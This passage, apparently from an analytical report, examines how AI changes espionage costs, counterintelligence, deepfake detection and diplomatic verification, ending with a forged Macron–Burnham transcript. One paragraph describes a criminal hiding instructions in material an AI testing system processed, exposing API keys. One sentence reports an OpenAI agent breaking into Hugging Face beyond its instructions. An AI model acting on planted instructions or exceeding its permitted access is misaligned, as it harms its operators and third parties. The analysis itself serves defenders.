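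Agents have also reduced the cost of watching people. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Axios that a single government employee can now automate work that used to take a team of analysts. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes him as saying that this makes state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments watch. In one of Anthropic's cases, which is closer to classic espionage, AI supported operators who copied a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with contacts inside Iran who already trusted him. The operators also compiled profiles of other Iranians that included their arrest records.

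### What a recruited source costs

Anthropic's explanation for these results is economic. AI cuts the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff about the same, so attackers do better by making more attempts with less effort on each. Whether the same reasoning applies to recruiting sources depends on what a service spends its money on. A simple formula for the cost of one recruited source is

a/p + h + (r/p)L

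Here a is the cost of one approach and p is the share of approached people who are recruited, so on average the service makes 1/p approaches for each source and spends a/p on them. Vetting and then running the source costs h. The chance that a person reports the approach to the authorities is r, and L is what the service loses when that happens, such as a cover identity, a server or an officer's ability to travel. Recruiting one source therefore leads to r/p reports on average, which cost (r/p)L in total.

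The numbers in this example are invented because no service publishes real ones. Suppose each approach by an officer costs $1,000 and one in 500 succeeds, so recruiting one source takes $500,000 in approaches. Vetting and running the source costs another $300,000. If 1 percent of the people approached report it, there are five reports for each source, which cost the service $100,000 at $20,000 each.

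| | Approaches | Vetting and running | Exposure | Cost per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers make the approaches | $500,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| AI makes them for $50 each | $25,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $425,000 |
| AI makes them, half as many succeed and twice as many people report them | $50,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | $750,000 |

If each approach costs a twentieth as much, the cost of a source falls by only about half, because vetting and running the source still costs $300,000. Most of that saving disappears if people respond worse to machines. In the last row, approaches make up only 7 percent of the total, so making them free would save just another $50,000. A service would gain more from better vetting or fewer reports than from cheaper messages.

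People may or may not respond worse to AI than to human officers. Volunteers in the romance-baiting experiment trusted the AI agent more than the human operators, which suggests that the success rate (p) might not fall. But officials flooded with cheap approaches would answer fewer of them and have more reason to complain to their security office. If the success rate halved, a rise in reporting from 1 percent to 2.75 percent of the people approached would be enough to make AI as expensive as officers.

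Exposure also gets worse as the operation grows. With $9 million to spend, the officers would recruit 10 sources, and investigators would receive 50 reports. Under the less favourable assumptions, the AI would recruit 12 sources by approaching 12,000 people, and investigators would have 240 reports to compare, almost five times as many. The formula treats each report as equally harmful, but a later report may let investigators connect the earlier ones, so L should rise with r.

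But L may be lower for software that works from abroad, since no officer risks arrest. If L fell from $20,000 to $5,000, the cost in the last row would fall from $750,000 to $450,000. This is the best argument for automation even if machines are worse at winning people over, and it is strongest for a service that counts only its own losses.

The cost of vetting could rise or fall. Some of the $300,000 pays for paperwork, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic shows how much paperwork agents can take over. Anthropic judged that the operator worked for an influence organisation under SVR control. The operator used Claude to write contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, to score articles by staff at a radio station and to recommend whom to dismiss. But the operator knew these employees' names and work, and the hard part of running a secret source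 is finding out whether the source is lying.

AI makes that part harder. Suppose $100,000 of the $300,000 pays for checking five candidates, at $20,000 each, to find one who is genuine. If AI makes invented stories so easy to produce that only one candidate in 15 is genuine, the checking costs $300,000 and h rises to $500,000. Together with the worse response to machines, this raises the cost of a source to $950,000, more than the officers' original figure. A service could then spend a lot on AI and end up with more expensive sources, roughly as the sceptics would predict.

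### Operations with little to vet or lose

The same formula gives a very different answer when h and L are small. In bulk hacking, attackers try many organisations and take what they can get. The files they steal may be uninteresting, but they rarely need years of attention. A saboteur hired for a single job also needs little vetting, and losing one does the service little harm.

The next table adds invented figures for hacking and for recruiting a saboteur. A hacking attempt costs $1,000 and one in 20 succeeds. Sorting the stolen data costs $2,000, and one attempt in ten is detected, which costs $1,000 to recover from. Approaching a potential saboteur costs $200, and one in 50 accepts, for a fee of $5,000. One in 20 reports the approach, which costs the operation $100. In each case AI cuts the cost of an attempt by 95 percent, and "worse response" again means half the success rate and twice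 the rate of exposure.

| Cost per success | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a worse response | Fall in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited source | $900,000 | $425,000 | $750,000 | 17% |
| Bulk hacking | $24,000 | $5,000 | $12,000 | 50% |
| One-off saboteur | $15,250 | $5,750 | $7,000 | 54% |

The exact percentages mean little, but the order would stay the same under most reasonable changes to them. Cheap attempts help most when the service can quickly tell whether an attempt has worked and abandon it if it hasn't. Operations of this kind should therefore grow fastest, and recruitment much more slowly.

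For hacking, the 2026 cases already fit this prediction. The Russian group's ability to rebuild its software automatically lowers L, and the lone activist needed almost no labour beyond their own. But Anthropic reports that several of the most serious break-ins it saw came from operations in which a person directed every step. A state that wants one particular secret may still prefer a few skilled people who take their time.

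No public case yet shows AI hiring saboteurs, so that part of the prediction remains unconfirmed. The formula also leaves out politics. If a hired arsonist kills someone, the government behind the attack may face expulsions and sanctions that cost it far more than $100, and a service that hires hundreds of strangers has little control over how careful they are. The service may also run out of people willing to burn down a warehouse for a few thousand dollars, and software cannot increase their number.

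Cheaper attacks also make less valuable targets worth attacking. Suppose a provincial hospital's files are worth $10,000 to a foreign service. The service would ignore the hospital if a successful break-in cost $24,000, but not if it cost $5,000. Anthropic describes this effect when it warns that marginal targets become viable. Files stolen from thousands of minor organisations could also help a service find people to recruit, because hospital and employer records show who is ill, in debt or under investigation.

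### What small states gain and lose

A small country's intelligence service might have a dozen capable hackers and a few dozen case officers. AI agents can now explore networks and sort stolen data, work that used to require the staff of a large service. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google expects attackers with few resources to gain this kind of capability. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that dangerous users now stand out for their skill at orchestration, which means arranging several agents and tools to complete a whole operation, rather than for their technical skill. A small team can learn orchestration, and anyone can download ready-made systems that do much of it.

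Small states gain less from using AI in recruitment, partly because they have fewer recruits over which to spread the upfront cost of building and securing the system, which the formula omits. Suppose the system costs $2 million. If AI saves $475,000 per source, as in the favourable case, the service breaks even at its fifth recruit. If it saves only $150,000, the service needs 14. A large service may recruit that many in a year, but a small one may take a decade, and by then the system will be obsolete.

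Small services also depend on models built by others. Anthropic shares information about misuse with the authorities, so a small state that runs its operations on an American model may be revealing its targets to Washington. An open-weight model avoids this risk, and a small service may not need the best model. According to Axios, all the government surveillance cases in Anthropic's September report involved its ordinary models rather than its most powerful ones. A government that cannot build a capability can also hire a contractor and deny its involvement later. Anthropic found commercial firms running influence operations for clients they did not disclose.

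Small states are worse off as targets. Their ministries hold valuable records, often with fewer people to protect them, and some used to be safe because nobody thought they were worth the effort of attacking. The Russian group took its 300,000 identity records from a North African authority even though its main interest was Ukraine. A country that had to worry about one serious foreign intelligence service may now have to worry about ten, plus an unknown number of students and activists, and will find it harder to tell the attackers apart.

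The gains are also uneven among small states. Some rich small countries have good engineers but weak espionage, and they can turn money into hacking capacity quickly. States that rely on a few officers with deep personal knowledge of a neighbour gain little, because AI agents do not replace that knowledge. But if Mulligan is right that human sources are becoming more valuable, these states' services could become more useful to larger allies.

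### When an organisation's own AI becomes a way in

Organisations that adopt AI tools to work faster give them access to files, accounts and other software. An attacker who gains control of a tool inherits that access. The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026 illustrates this, although the thieves wanted money rather than secrets. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

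The attack on Binance began in June, when an employee downloaded a tampered software tool, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance replaced the employee's computer and changed the passwords. In September another engineer interviewed for a fake job, met the company's supposed chief executive in a video call, and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets. The theft took place nine days later.

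*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) also lists the interview, the tampered tool and the AI tool as the three elements in Binance's account. The fake job offer resembles the approach Chinese recruiters use through their consulting firms, but the engineer did not have to betray anyone. The attackers needed only access to one computer, and the AI tool helped them reach colleagues they had not deceived.

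Intelligence services protect secrets by limiting each employee to the files the job requires. An AI assistant that helps a whole department needs access to much more than any one member of it. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would therefore be valuable to an opponent, even on a network with no connection to the internet. Without an assistant, a source inside the agency can copy only the files he can open himself. If he can get an assistant to retrieve the rest, a junior employee may be worth almost as much to a foreign service as a senior one. Recruiting that employee would cost the same but yield more, so AI could make recruitment more attractive.

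Attackers have already tricked AI tools into revealing secrets. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who hid malicious instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system processed. The system exposed keys that let software use several AI providers' models. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days, but failed to reach the intended target, a then-unreleased Claude model.

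An attacker who uses stolen keys to an AI service does so at the victim's expense, and the provider's records show the victim's name. The French-speaking activist worked on stolen keys for a month. An intelligence service that did the same could make an operation look like the work of a company in another country, without inventing a person to take the blame. Microsoft also warns that attackers exploit AI systems to steal data and computing capacity.

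A service's agents might also exceed their instructions. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Otto says the incident did not appear aimed at specific targets. If a service's agent did the same to an ally's ministry, the ally would be unlikely to believe that no officer had ordered it.

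## How counterintelligence can respond

An intelligence service that approaches thousands of people needs nearly all of them to keep quiet about it. Mass recruitment can therefore help counterintelligence, the work of detecting, preventing and exploiting other states' espionage, if enough of those people report the approach.

### Warnings and reports

The people whose reports led the FBI to the 13 fake consulting websites had each noticed only a small oddity and probably did not know that others had similar stories, but investigators could put the reports together. According to the Justice Department, the FBI then placed warning pages on the seized sites, so returning consultants would learn that something was wrong. Tucker reports that the FBI believes more such sites exist and has asked the public to help find them.

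An intelligence service that approaches enough people will almost certainly be reported. If each person has a probability r of reporting an approach, the chance of at least one report after n approaches is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Suppose r is 1 percent. An officer who approaches ten people has about a 10 percent chance of causing a report, while software that approaches 500 has a 99 percent chance. A report becomes more likely than not after 69 approaches. If public warnings raised r to 2 percent, it would take only 35.

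A careful service would limit what one report could expose by giving each small group of targets a different company, server and payment route. Language models make these companies easy to invent. The operators of the 13 sites had partly separated their sites in this way. According to intelNews, someone registered the fake Horizzen site in India and similar sites in Pakistan and Thailand, yet investigators still connected them. A service could also pay people in an ordinary way, which would give them less to report.

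In a case study published with the *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, says that candidates have often already shared information by the time they become suspicious. The bulletin warns that such people have faced prosecution, dismissal and the loss of their security clearance. This warning may deter someone who has not yet written anything, but someone who has already sold reports has a good reason to stay silent, and the recruiter can use that fear to demand more. A promise of leniency for people who come forward early would weaken the recruiter's hold, but the bulletin does not offer one.

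Former officials are harder to warn than serving ones because they no longer get security briefings, and they may need work. In April 2025, during the mass layoffs of American federal employees, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Online Targeting of USG Employees* (2025) warned both groups about consulting firms, headhunters and think tanks that were fronts for foreign intelligence.

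### Britain's "Think Before You Link"

Britain has run the best-known campaign of this kind. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a government security body, launched "Think Before You Link" across the civil service in April 2021. It advised civil servants to recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and remove the person from their network.

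The figures in CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) measure the campaign's reach. It went to more than 450,000 civil servants, visits to its website rose by 3,630 percent in a month, and a short run of LinkedIn adverts drew over 85,000 video views. These figures do not show that anyone refused a connection request or reported an approach.

The National Protective Security Authority, the part of MI5 that replaced CPNI, suggests in *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for managers, that employers measure the effect of a 12-week campaign by recording baseline figures beforehand, then counting reports and surveying staff afterwards. That could show an effect, though a rise in reports might also mean that foreign services had made more approaches. Employers may have done this privately, but no results appear to be public.

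Surveys show that many social media users are still vulnerable to fake profiles. When the campaign's mobile app came out in 2022, the University of Portsmouth reported that 53 percent of LinkedIn and Facebook users surveyed could not name a state that posts such profiles. Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025), in *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, surveyed 2,000 British professionals and judged a quarter of them ill-prepared. These people either did not check connection requests or accepted them despite warning signs, and some accepted everyone.

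The University of Portsmouth's *Research reveals how fake social media accounts could be the cause* (2025) concludes that asking people to police themselves is not working well. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the survey did not compare people who had seen the campaign with similar people who had not. Without the campaign, the share of people who were ill-prepared might have been a third.

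They also found that professionals who preferred to connect with people like themselves tended to reject suspicious profiles, while those who enjoyed meeting different people were more likely to accept them. The first group's preference protects them only when a fake profile seems unlike them, and a model can invent a recruiter with the target's home town, university and hobbies in a few seconds.

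The campaign's advice also fits an older method, in which strangers send the target requests. An applicant who answers one of the recruiters' job adverts has made the first contact, so asking "recognise the profile?" is little help. Wired-Gov's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026), a British notice about the bulletin, therefore refers job seekers to separate guidance.

Button and colleagues also want regulators to make the platforms do more. Trend Micro's *A Growing Goldmine* reports that LinkedIn began to tackle fake profiles in the second half of 2021, blocking 11.9 million fake accounts at registration and removing another 4.4 million before any user complained. Many still get through. A volunteer who uses the name The Profiler writes in *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed* that their reports have helped remove more than 53,000 fake job adverts and 7,000 fake profiles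 since 2023. These figures are self-reported, and most of the fakes presumably came from ordinary swindlers. But if one person can find so many, a state can probably keep a few dozen of its own online.

### Checking who is calling

A separate-channel check means confirming a message by contacting its supposed sender through another route that the recipient already trusts. Panyi did this when he wrote to Hungary's former foreign minister in their old email conversation, and the Lithuanians did it when they asked Kyiv about the false Umerov. Such checks take a few minutes and work equally well however good the voice clone is. The public cases are biased in favour of these checks, however, because a victim who never checked may never have discovered the deception.

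The checks work best when several people receive the same approach. If an impostor calls five advisers who each check unusual requests four times out of five, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will fail to check and will tell the impostor something. But there is only about a 0.03 percent chance that none of them will check, so the impostor will almost certainly be exposed, provided that whoever checks warns the others quickly.

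Code words work when there is no time to call back. Two people agree in person on a word that the caller must give, and someone who has only cloned the voice will not know it. A reused word is weak, because anyone who has tapped one call can use it on the next. A list of single-use words avoids that problem, but the two people must not send the list through the phone or account it is meant to protect. Code words need preparation, so they suit a minister and a close aide better than officials who have never met.

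Platforms can take on some of the work of checking identities by verifying accounts. In October 2022 LinkedIn began to show whether a user had confirmed a work email address or telephone number. This helps against someone posing as an employee of a real ministry, who should not be able to confirm an address there. It does little against an invented consultancy, because its creators can set up a website and confirm an email address on it. It also doesn't stop someone using a stolen identity, like the North Korean worker at KnowBe4.

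A service can get round all three measures by stealing the trusted channel. Russian hackers who take over a Signal account can answer a message sent to confirm who is writing. Calling a landline or asking a colleague in the same building would then be safer. If the sender is invented, there is nobody to call, so the target has to check the organisation instead. Someone who had looked up the real Horizzen's number and called Brisbane would have learned that it was not hiring.

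### Detection software and the rarity of fakes

Detection software learns from examples of real and synthetic media, then gives each new recording a score. The user or the vendor sets the score above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

Laboratory scores overstate how well deepfake detectors work in practice. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight video and image detectors on a new collection that included clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. Detectors that scored about 99 percent on a standard older collection fell to 68.2 percent on real-world deepfakes. Most of the older collections rely on forgery methods more than three years old. Ordinary edits such as subtitles, stickers and skin-smoothing filters also cover or blur the traces that detectors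 look for. Training on the newer material improved accuracy on other collections by about 10 percent.

Voice detectors have improved quickly, at least on clean recordings. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes a ranking by the company Podonos, which tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half of them real. The leading system in May misclassified 1.95 percent of the clips. By late October, two models from Neural Defend, the authors' own company, made three errors each. Podonos does not reveal which clips are real, but the real speech comes from public collections that any company could have used in training.

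The other commercial systems varied widely. Hive's missed 30.5 percent of the fakes, and Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7 percent of the real recordings it accepted. Nine of the eleven systems that anyone can download did little better than guessing. Podonos has prepared versions of the clips that imitate landline and mobile calls, which are closer to what a ministry would need, but has not yet published results for them.

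People are no substitute for software in detecting fake voices. They have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting fakes. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants identified 71.2 percent of fake voices, about the same as in earlier research, but their accuracy on genuine recordings was 64.1 percent, compared with 72.7 percent earlier.

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 calls, of which 10 are fake, and its detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real calls. It will catch nine fakes and flag about 500 real calls, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms will be correct. The table applies the published error rates to the same 10,000 calls.

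| Detector | Real recordings wrongly flagged | Fakes caught | False alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented example | 5% | 90% | 500 | 9 |
| Neural Defend, October 2026 | 0.1% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Pindrop, October 2026 | 6.2% | 96.3% | 619 | 10 |
| Hive, October 2026 | 2.4% | 69.5% | 240 | 7 |
| Reality Defender, October 2026 | 53.7% | 96.4% | 5,365 | 10 |
| Human listeners | 35.9% | 71.2% | 3,586 | 7 |

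Only the best system would be right about half the time, and only if real telephone calls were as easy to judge as studio clips, which they probably are not. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that had perfect scores on three parts of a competition but, on the fourth, wrongly flagged 11.25 percent of real recordings it had not seen before. Its developers suspect the errors came from a rule they had added, which treated any file with an unusual sampling rate as fake. At that rate, 10,000 genuine calls would produce more than 1,100 false alarms.

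False alarms matter less if they are quick to check. If staff respond to each alarm with a five-minute call back, the 509 alarms in the invented example would take about 42 hours, whereas calling everyone back would take more than 800. Staff can also run the software only on calls that are already odd, such as an urgent request from an unfamiliar number. If 10 of 100 such calls are fake, the same detector will flag nine of the fakes and four or five genuine calls.

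Screening live calls for synthetic speech is harder than checking recordings. *SENTRY* (2026), which proposes a screening system inside the telephone network, notes that the system must decide within the first seconds of a call. An attacker can evade detection by calling over a bad line, using a voice generator too new for the detector's training, or buying the same detector and testing fakes until one passes. A skilled human mimic would also pass, because the software looks only for synthetic speech.

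### What AI companies can see

AI companies now do a new kind of counterintelligence work. When an operator uses a commercial model, the company has a record of the instructions, the drafts and when the operator worked. Security services usually work back from a victim to the culprit, whereas the company starts with the culprit's account and finds the victims in the instructions. This allowed Anthropic to warn the organisations attacked by Chinese hackers using Claude in September 2025.

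Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on operations like these, which give other defenders examples to learn from and sometimes technical traces to search for on their own networks. The companies also close the accounts involved. This interrupts the operator and destroys the work in progress, but the operator can open a new account or switch to another company's model.

Closing an account also alerts the operator. Counterintelligence services have always had to choose between arresting a spy and watching to see where the spy leads. A company that keeps watching an account learns more about the operation, but its software keeps helping the operator steal from victims. Anthropic's ten-day response to the September 2025 campaign was quick compared with a typical counterespionage investigation.

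AI companies can detect hacking much more easily than recruitment. A request to break into a ministry's mail server is suspicious even if the operator gives an innocent reason, as the Chinese group did, but a request for a warm message congratulating a scientist on a new paper looks ordinary. That is presumably why the safety filters in the romance-baiting experiment caught nothing. The companies' reports would therefore describe many more hackers than recruiters even if intelligence services used AI equally for hacking and recruitment.

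This scrutiny doesn't cover open-weight models or models that a state builds or controls. A Chinese company that caught its own country's intelligence service misusing a model would be unlikely to say so in public. Relying on open-weight models puts hackers at some disadvantage, because the best ones are months behind the strongest commercial models and hacking benefits from every improvement. It hardly matters to recruiters, because an older model can already write a friendly message.

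AI companies have no public mandate to catch spies, and no court approves their searches of their own records. They will sometimes ban honest security researchers whose work looks like an attack. They also sell to governments. An American company that sells to the CIA has less reason to expose an American operation than a Chinese one, so its reports will show some countries' espionage more fully than others'.

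### Searching for spies in data

Counterintelligence services can also use AI. They have long held more records than they could read, including travel bookings, phone locations and payments. Software can search these for two people who are repeatedly in the same place, or for an employee whose trips match the movements of a foreign officer. Mulligan expects security services to adapt the tools that police forces use to predict crime, so they can guess where a case officer will next meet a source. He adds that case officers can run the same tools to see which routes look suspicious, and recommends that they then rely on their own idiosyncratic judgement, which the software cannot predict as easily.

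False alarms, which make call screening impractical, are a worse problem when software flags people. Suppose a government searches the records of 100,000 people with security clearances, ten of whom are spies. If the software finds eight spies and wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, investigators will have to look into about 1,000 innocent people along with the eight spies. At two weeks for each inquiry, that is nearly 40 years of work for one investigator. Investigating only people who also fail a second, unrelated test with the same error rate would cut the number of innocent people to about ten. But real tests are seldom unrelated. Someone with a foreign spouse and parents abroad will travel more, send money overseas and make more international calls, and so may fail every test.

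An inquiry can cut an innocent official off from classified work for months. In the 1990s, the FBI spent years hunting for a spy in the CIA and settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, whom the agency suspended. The spy was Robert Hanssen, who worked for the FBI. Investigators had mistaken a map of Kelley's jogging route for a plan of places to leave secret material. Software can find thousands of similar coincidences in an afternoon.

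A disciplined spy may leave little for the software to find. Ana Montes took no salary from Cuba and memorised documents instead of carrying them out of the office, so neither her bank account nor a log of copied files would have exposed her. Search software is more likely to catch sources who are greedy or careless, or whose foreign handlers are careless.

AI could also help a service vet its own sources. Mulligan suggests that small drones could follow a source abroad and check whether he works where he claims, meets the people he mentions and lives as he says. Mulligan also cites a lie-detection system that relies on tiny facial movements, gaze and head position.

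Drones and lie detectors are poorly suited to exposing a well-made trap. A counterintelligence service will often choose a real employee as its false source, so a drone that followed him to his office would confirm his story. The service can also feed false information to a genuine official who passes it on believing it is true, so a lie detector could not catch him. A drone following a source through a hostile capital might also attract the attention of the local police. The tools are better at catching amateurs, such as someone who sells reports from a ministry where he no longer works.

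Screening volunteers who walk into an embassy risks turning away a valuable source like Tolkachev. Mulligan proposes AI screening in which ordinary embassy staff would send the bad prospects away. He also describes a safer use, in which the system only helps an officer weigh the risks and benefits of a meeting, and the officer can overrule it.

### What the law allows

Governments can often disrupt recruiters without proving espionage. To seize the 13 websites, the FBI alleged a conspiracy involving bribery of officials, identity theft and international money laundering, crimes that don't require proof that a foreign state was behind them. This helped because the operators denied that any government was involved and some of them were overseas. But a seizure removes only a web address, and similar sites soon appeared.

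Britain's National Security Act 2023 made it easier to prosecute the people whom foreign services hire. The act makes it a crime to help a foreign intelligence service even if no secret changes hands, and prosecutors used it against Dylan Earl and Jake Reeves over the London warehouse fire. It can cover someone who should reasonably have known that their conduct might help such a service with activities relating to Britain. That might include a consultant who wrote reports for a mysterious client. Each public warning makes it harder for such a person to plead ignorance and gives them another reason not to come forward.

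Laws on data search affect many more people. The European Union's AI Act forbids police from predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile, but it exempts systems that governments use only for national security. National law therefore has to set the limits on counterintelligence services. intelNews reported in August 2026 that Germany was set to enact its most sweeping intelligence reforms since the Second World War.

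In any such reform, whom the software may search matters as much as how much data it may use. At the error rate in the example above, a search of 100,000 people with clearances wrongly flags about 1,000 of them. A search of Germany's roughly 70 million adults would wrongly flag about 700,000, most of whom have never had access to secrets. The wider search might also find some people hired for sabotage, who don't need a clearance, but a service could look for them more efficiently by starting from a tip, a payment or a recruiter's account.

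## How governments' communication with each other is affected

Diplomats checked who had sent a message long before software could clone a voice. A new ambassador presents a signed letter from one head of state to another, so the host government knows whom the ambassador speaks for. Embassies and foreign ministries exchange formal notes that carry a signature or a seal. A government that wants to protest summons the ambassador, who listens in person and reports home in code. To fake any of this, a forger would have to imitate someone the ministry's staff have met.

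During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so the two governments set up a direct line the following year. It carried typed text because officials feared that leaders would misunderstand each other's speech. Operators encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once, and the two embassies delivered the tapes. Someone who tapped the cable could not read the traffic or easily insert a believable message without a stolen tape. The operators sent test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis.

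When leaders speak by telephone, their offices usually arrange the time and connect the call. Interpreters and note-takers listen on each side, so each government has its own record. The record the White House released of Donald Trump's call to Volodymyr Zelenskyy in July 2019 includes a note that it is not verbatim and is based on the notes and memories of the staff who listened.

### From the switchboard to the personal phone

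Mobile phones let leaders contact each other without officials arranging it. In 2017, during his first months in office, Trump encouraged foreign leaders to call his mobile. In June 2025 he published a screenshot of a flattering private message from Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general. A forged screenshot would have looked the same, and the public knew this one was real only because Trump and NATO both said so.

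Encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp protect messages from eavesdroppers, so the cybersecurity agency CISA has advised senior American officials to use them since December 2024, and it updated that advice in November 2025. But encryption does not verify the identity of the person who opened an account. The person who impersonated Rubio on Signal exploited this, much as the hoaxers Vovan and Lexus had long exploited a similar weakness in telephone calls.

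| Channel | How the receiver knows the sender | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Formal note | Signature, seal and delivery by the embassy | The seal, and a messenger the ministry knows |
| Summoned ambassador | Staff have met the ambassador | To replace a familiar person |
| Hotline | Secret keys exchanged beforehand | The keys and access to the line |
| Call between leaders' offices | Staff on both sides arranged it | To deceive the staff as well as the leader |
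| Message to a personal phone | A name, number or account | A number that looks right, or a stolen account |
| Leaked transcript | There is no sender to check | A text file |

### A call that never took place

On 30 November or 1 December 2026 (reports differ), an account called Well-wisher81 on the blogging site Medium posted a supposed transcript of a telephone call on 16 October between Emmanuel Macron, the French president, and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. The text was in Japanese with an English translation, and the post did not explain why. The account had never posted before.

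Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) reprints the English version. In it, Macron says that Ukraine must stay in the war until at least 2029. Burnham wants Russia to lose Crimea and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and he offers MI6's help after Macron's successful "operation" against Viktor Orbán, the former Hungarian prime minister. Macron says that Russians will always be Asians and never had a culture of their own. In the transcript, the two men admit to much of what Moscow accuses Europe of.

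The Japanese version of the transcript got Burnham's name wrong, and the English version included the phrase "We must make ensure" (Lisova, 2026, *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript*, drawing on the independent Russian outlet Agentstvo). The story also appeared on the site of CAJ News Africa, a South African outlet that in 2019 republished material from a news agency linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the founder of Wagner. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news site, says that CAJ covered the transcript before it was on Medium, in which case somebody must have given CAJ the text.

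Pro-war Telegram channels began circulating the transcript at 9.14 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December. Within 13 minutes, the state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti had reported it, and Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, had condemned the two leaders' chauvinism. More than 1,900 posts about it appeared on Telegram in just over three hours. Thirteen minutes is hardly long enough to get a comment from Paris and London, so the agencies either did not check the transcript or knew about it in advance.

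Russian officials then built on the story. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, raised the possibility of a nuclear strike while conceding that the transcript could be fake. On 3 December the defence ministry said that European leaders planned to isolate Kaliningrad by early 2027 with drones passed off as Ukrainian. The ministry threatened to respond with all its forces. A deputy prime minister assured the public that Kaliningrad had enough medicine for a siege.

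Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds to believe" the transcript was authentic, and the Kremlin said it had examined the document very carefully, according to The New Indian Express' *Russia summons envoys over Macron-Burnham 'fake' transcript* (2026). Lavrov also spoke of a leaked recording, but the Medium post his ministry linked to had no audio, according to Teige's *Kremlin Pushes Fake Macron–Burnham Call* (2026).

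Russia's foreign ministry summoned the French and British ambassadors. ABC News' *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026) reports that Nigel Casey, the British ambassador, spent about half an hour there on 4 December and told reporters that the transcript was a forgery. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his denial but continued to call the transcript "leaked". A summons is among the most reliable channels governments have, and Casey could be certain that the complaint came from the Russian government, but the grounds for it were false.

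Downing Street said the two leaders had not spoken on 16 October, and that it publishes readouts, or official summaries, of all the prime minister's conversations with other leaders. Readouts are weak evidence about what leaders say in private. *PM meeting with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the readout of Macron's visit on 3 September, opens with Burnham thanking him for the loan of the Bayeux Tapestry.

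On the afternoon of 4 December the two governments issued a joint denial, which called the transcript a "crude attempt at disinformation". *A joint statement from Downing Street and the Élysée Palace* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) appeared on the British government's website, and the Élysée (2026) posted it on its own site within minutes. Publishing it on both sites was a simple way to authenticate it, because a forger would have had to control both.

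Sources close to the Kremlin told Meduza that the Social Design Agency, a group of political consultants who work for Russia's presidential administration, had made up the transcript. The United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned the agency over earlier disinformation campaigns. The account is plausible, but the sources are anonymous. Nobody has shown that AI played a part. A current language model would rarely write "We must make ensure", so the mistake is weak evidence that a person or a poor translation program produced the English.

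### What the text file achieved

The forgery appeared just as European governments were trying to join American-led talks on ending the war. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the transcript made their participation "very problematic", and Lavrov saw no point in talking to the two leaders or their teams. Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia’s fake transcript of a call* (2026) reports a theory that the forgery was meant to exclude Europe from the talks.

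The transcript also came up in the negotiations. On 4 December the national security advisers of Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland met Trump's envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, along with officials from Ukraine, NATO and the European Union. Zadorozhnyy (2026) reports in *'Everyone was in shock'* that the envoys raised the forgery. One person familiar with the talks thought the envoys did not believe it "but they played along". Another said the envoys described the concern it was causing in Russia and urged the Europeans to deny it publicly if it was false. Either way, France and Britain had to respond to a false accusation in front of the government whose support they most needed.

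This success is easy to exaggerate. Russia had opposed a European role before the transcript existed, and the talks had already stalled, so the forgery gave Moscow a pretext for a position it already held. *Fake Russia call between leaders of UK and France could fuel escalation* (Cole, 2026) quotes one Russian Telegram channel that called the transcript an obvious and badly made fake, and another that said the national media had been ordered to report it and were unhappy about doing so.

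Moscow might not have needed a document. In December 2025 it accused Ukraine of launching 91 drones at one of Vladimir Putin's residences. Kyiv denied it, but Putin raised the accusation with Trump by telephone. A transcript gives officials and broadcasters something to quote, but a government spokesman can start a dispute by making a claim without one.

In *The Long Con of the Fake Macron-Burnham Transcript*, Burrell (2026) argues that Russia planted the forgery so that officials could cite it in a year's time as established history, after most people had forgotten the denial. This is a guess, but it will be confirmed if Russian officials justify some action around Kaliningrad by referring to what Macron and Burnham "agreed".

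### The liar's dividend

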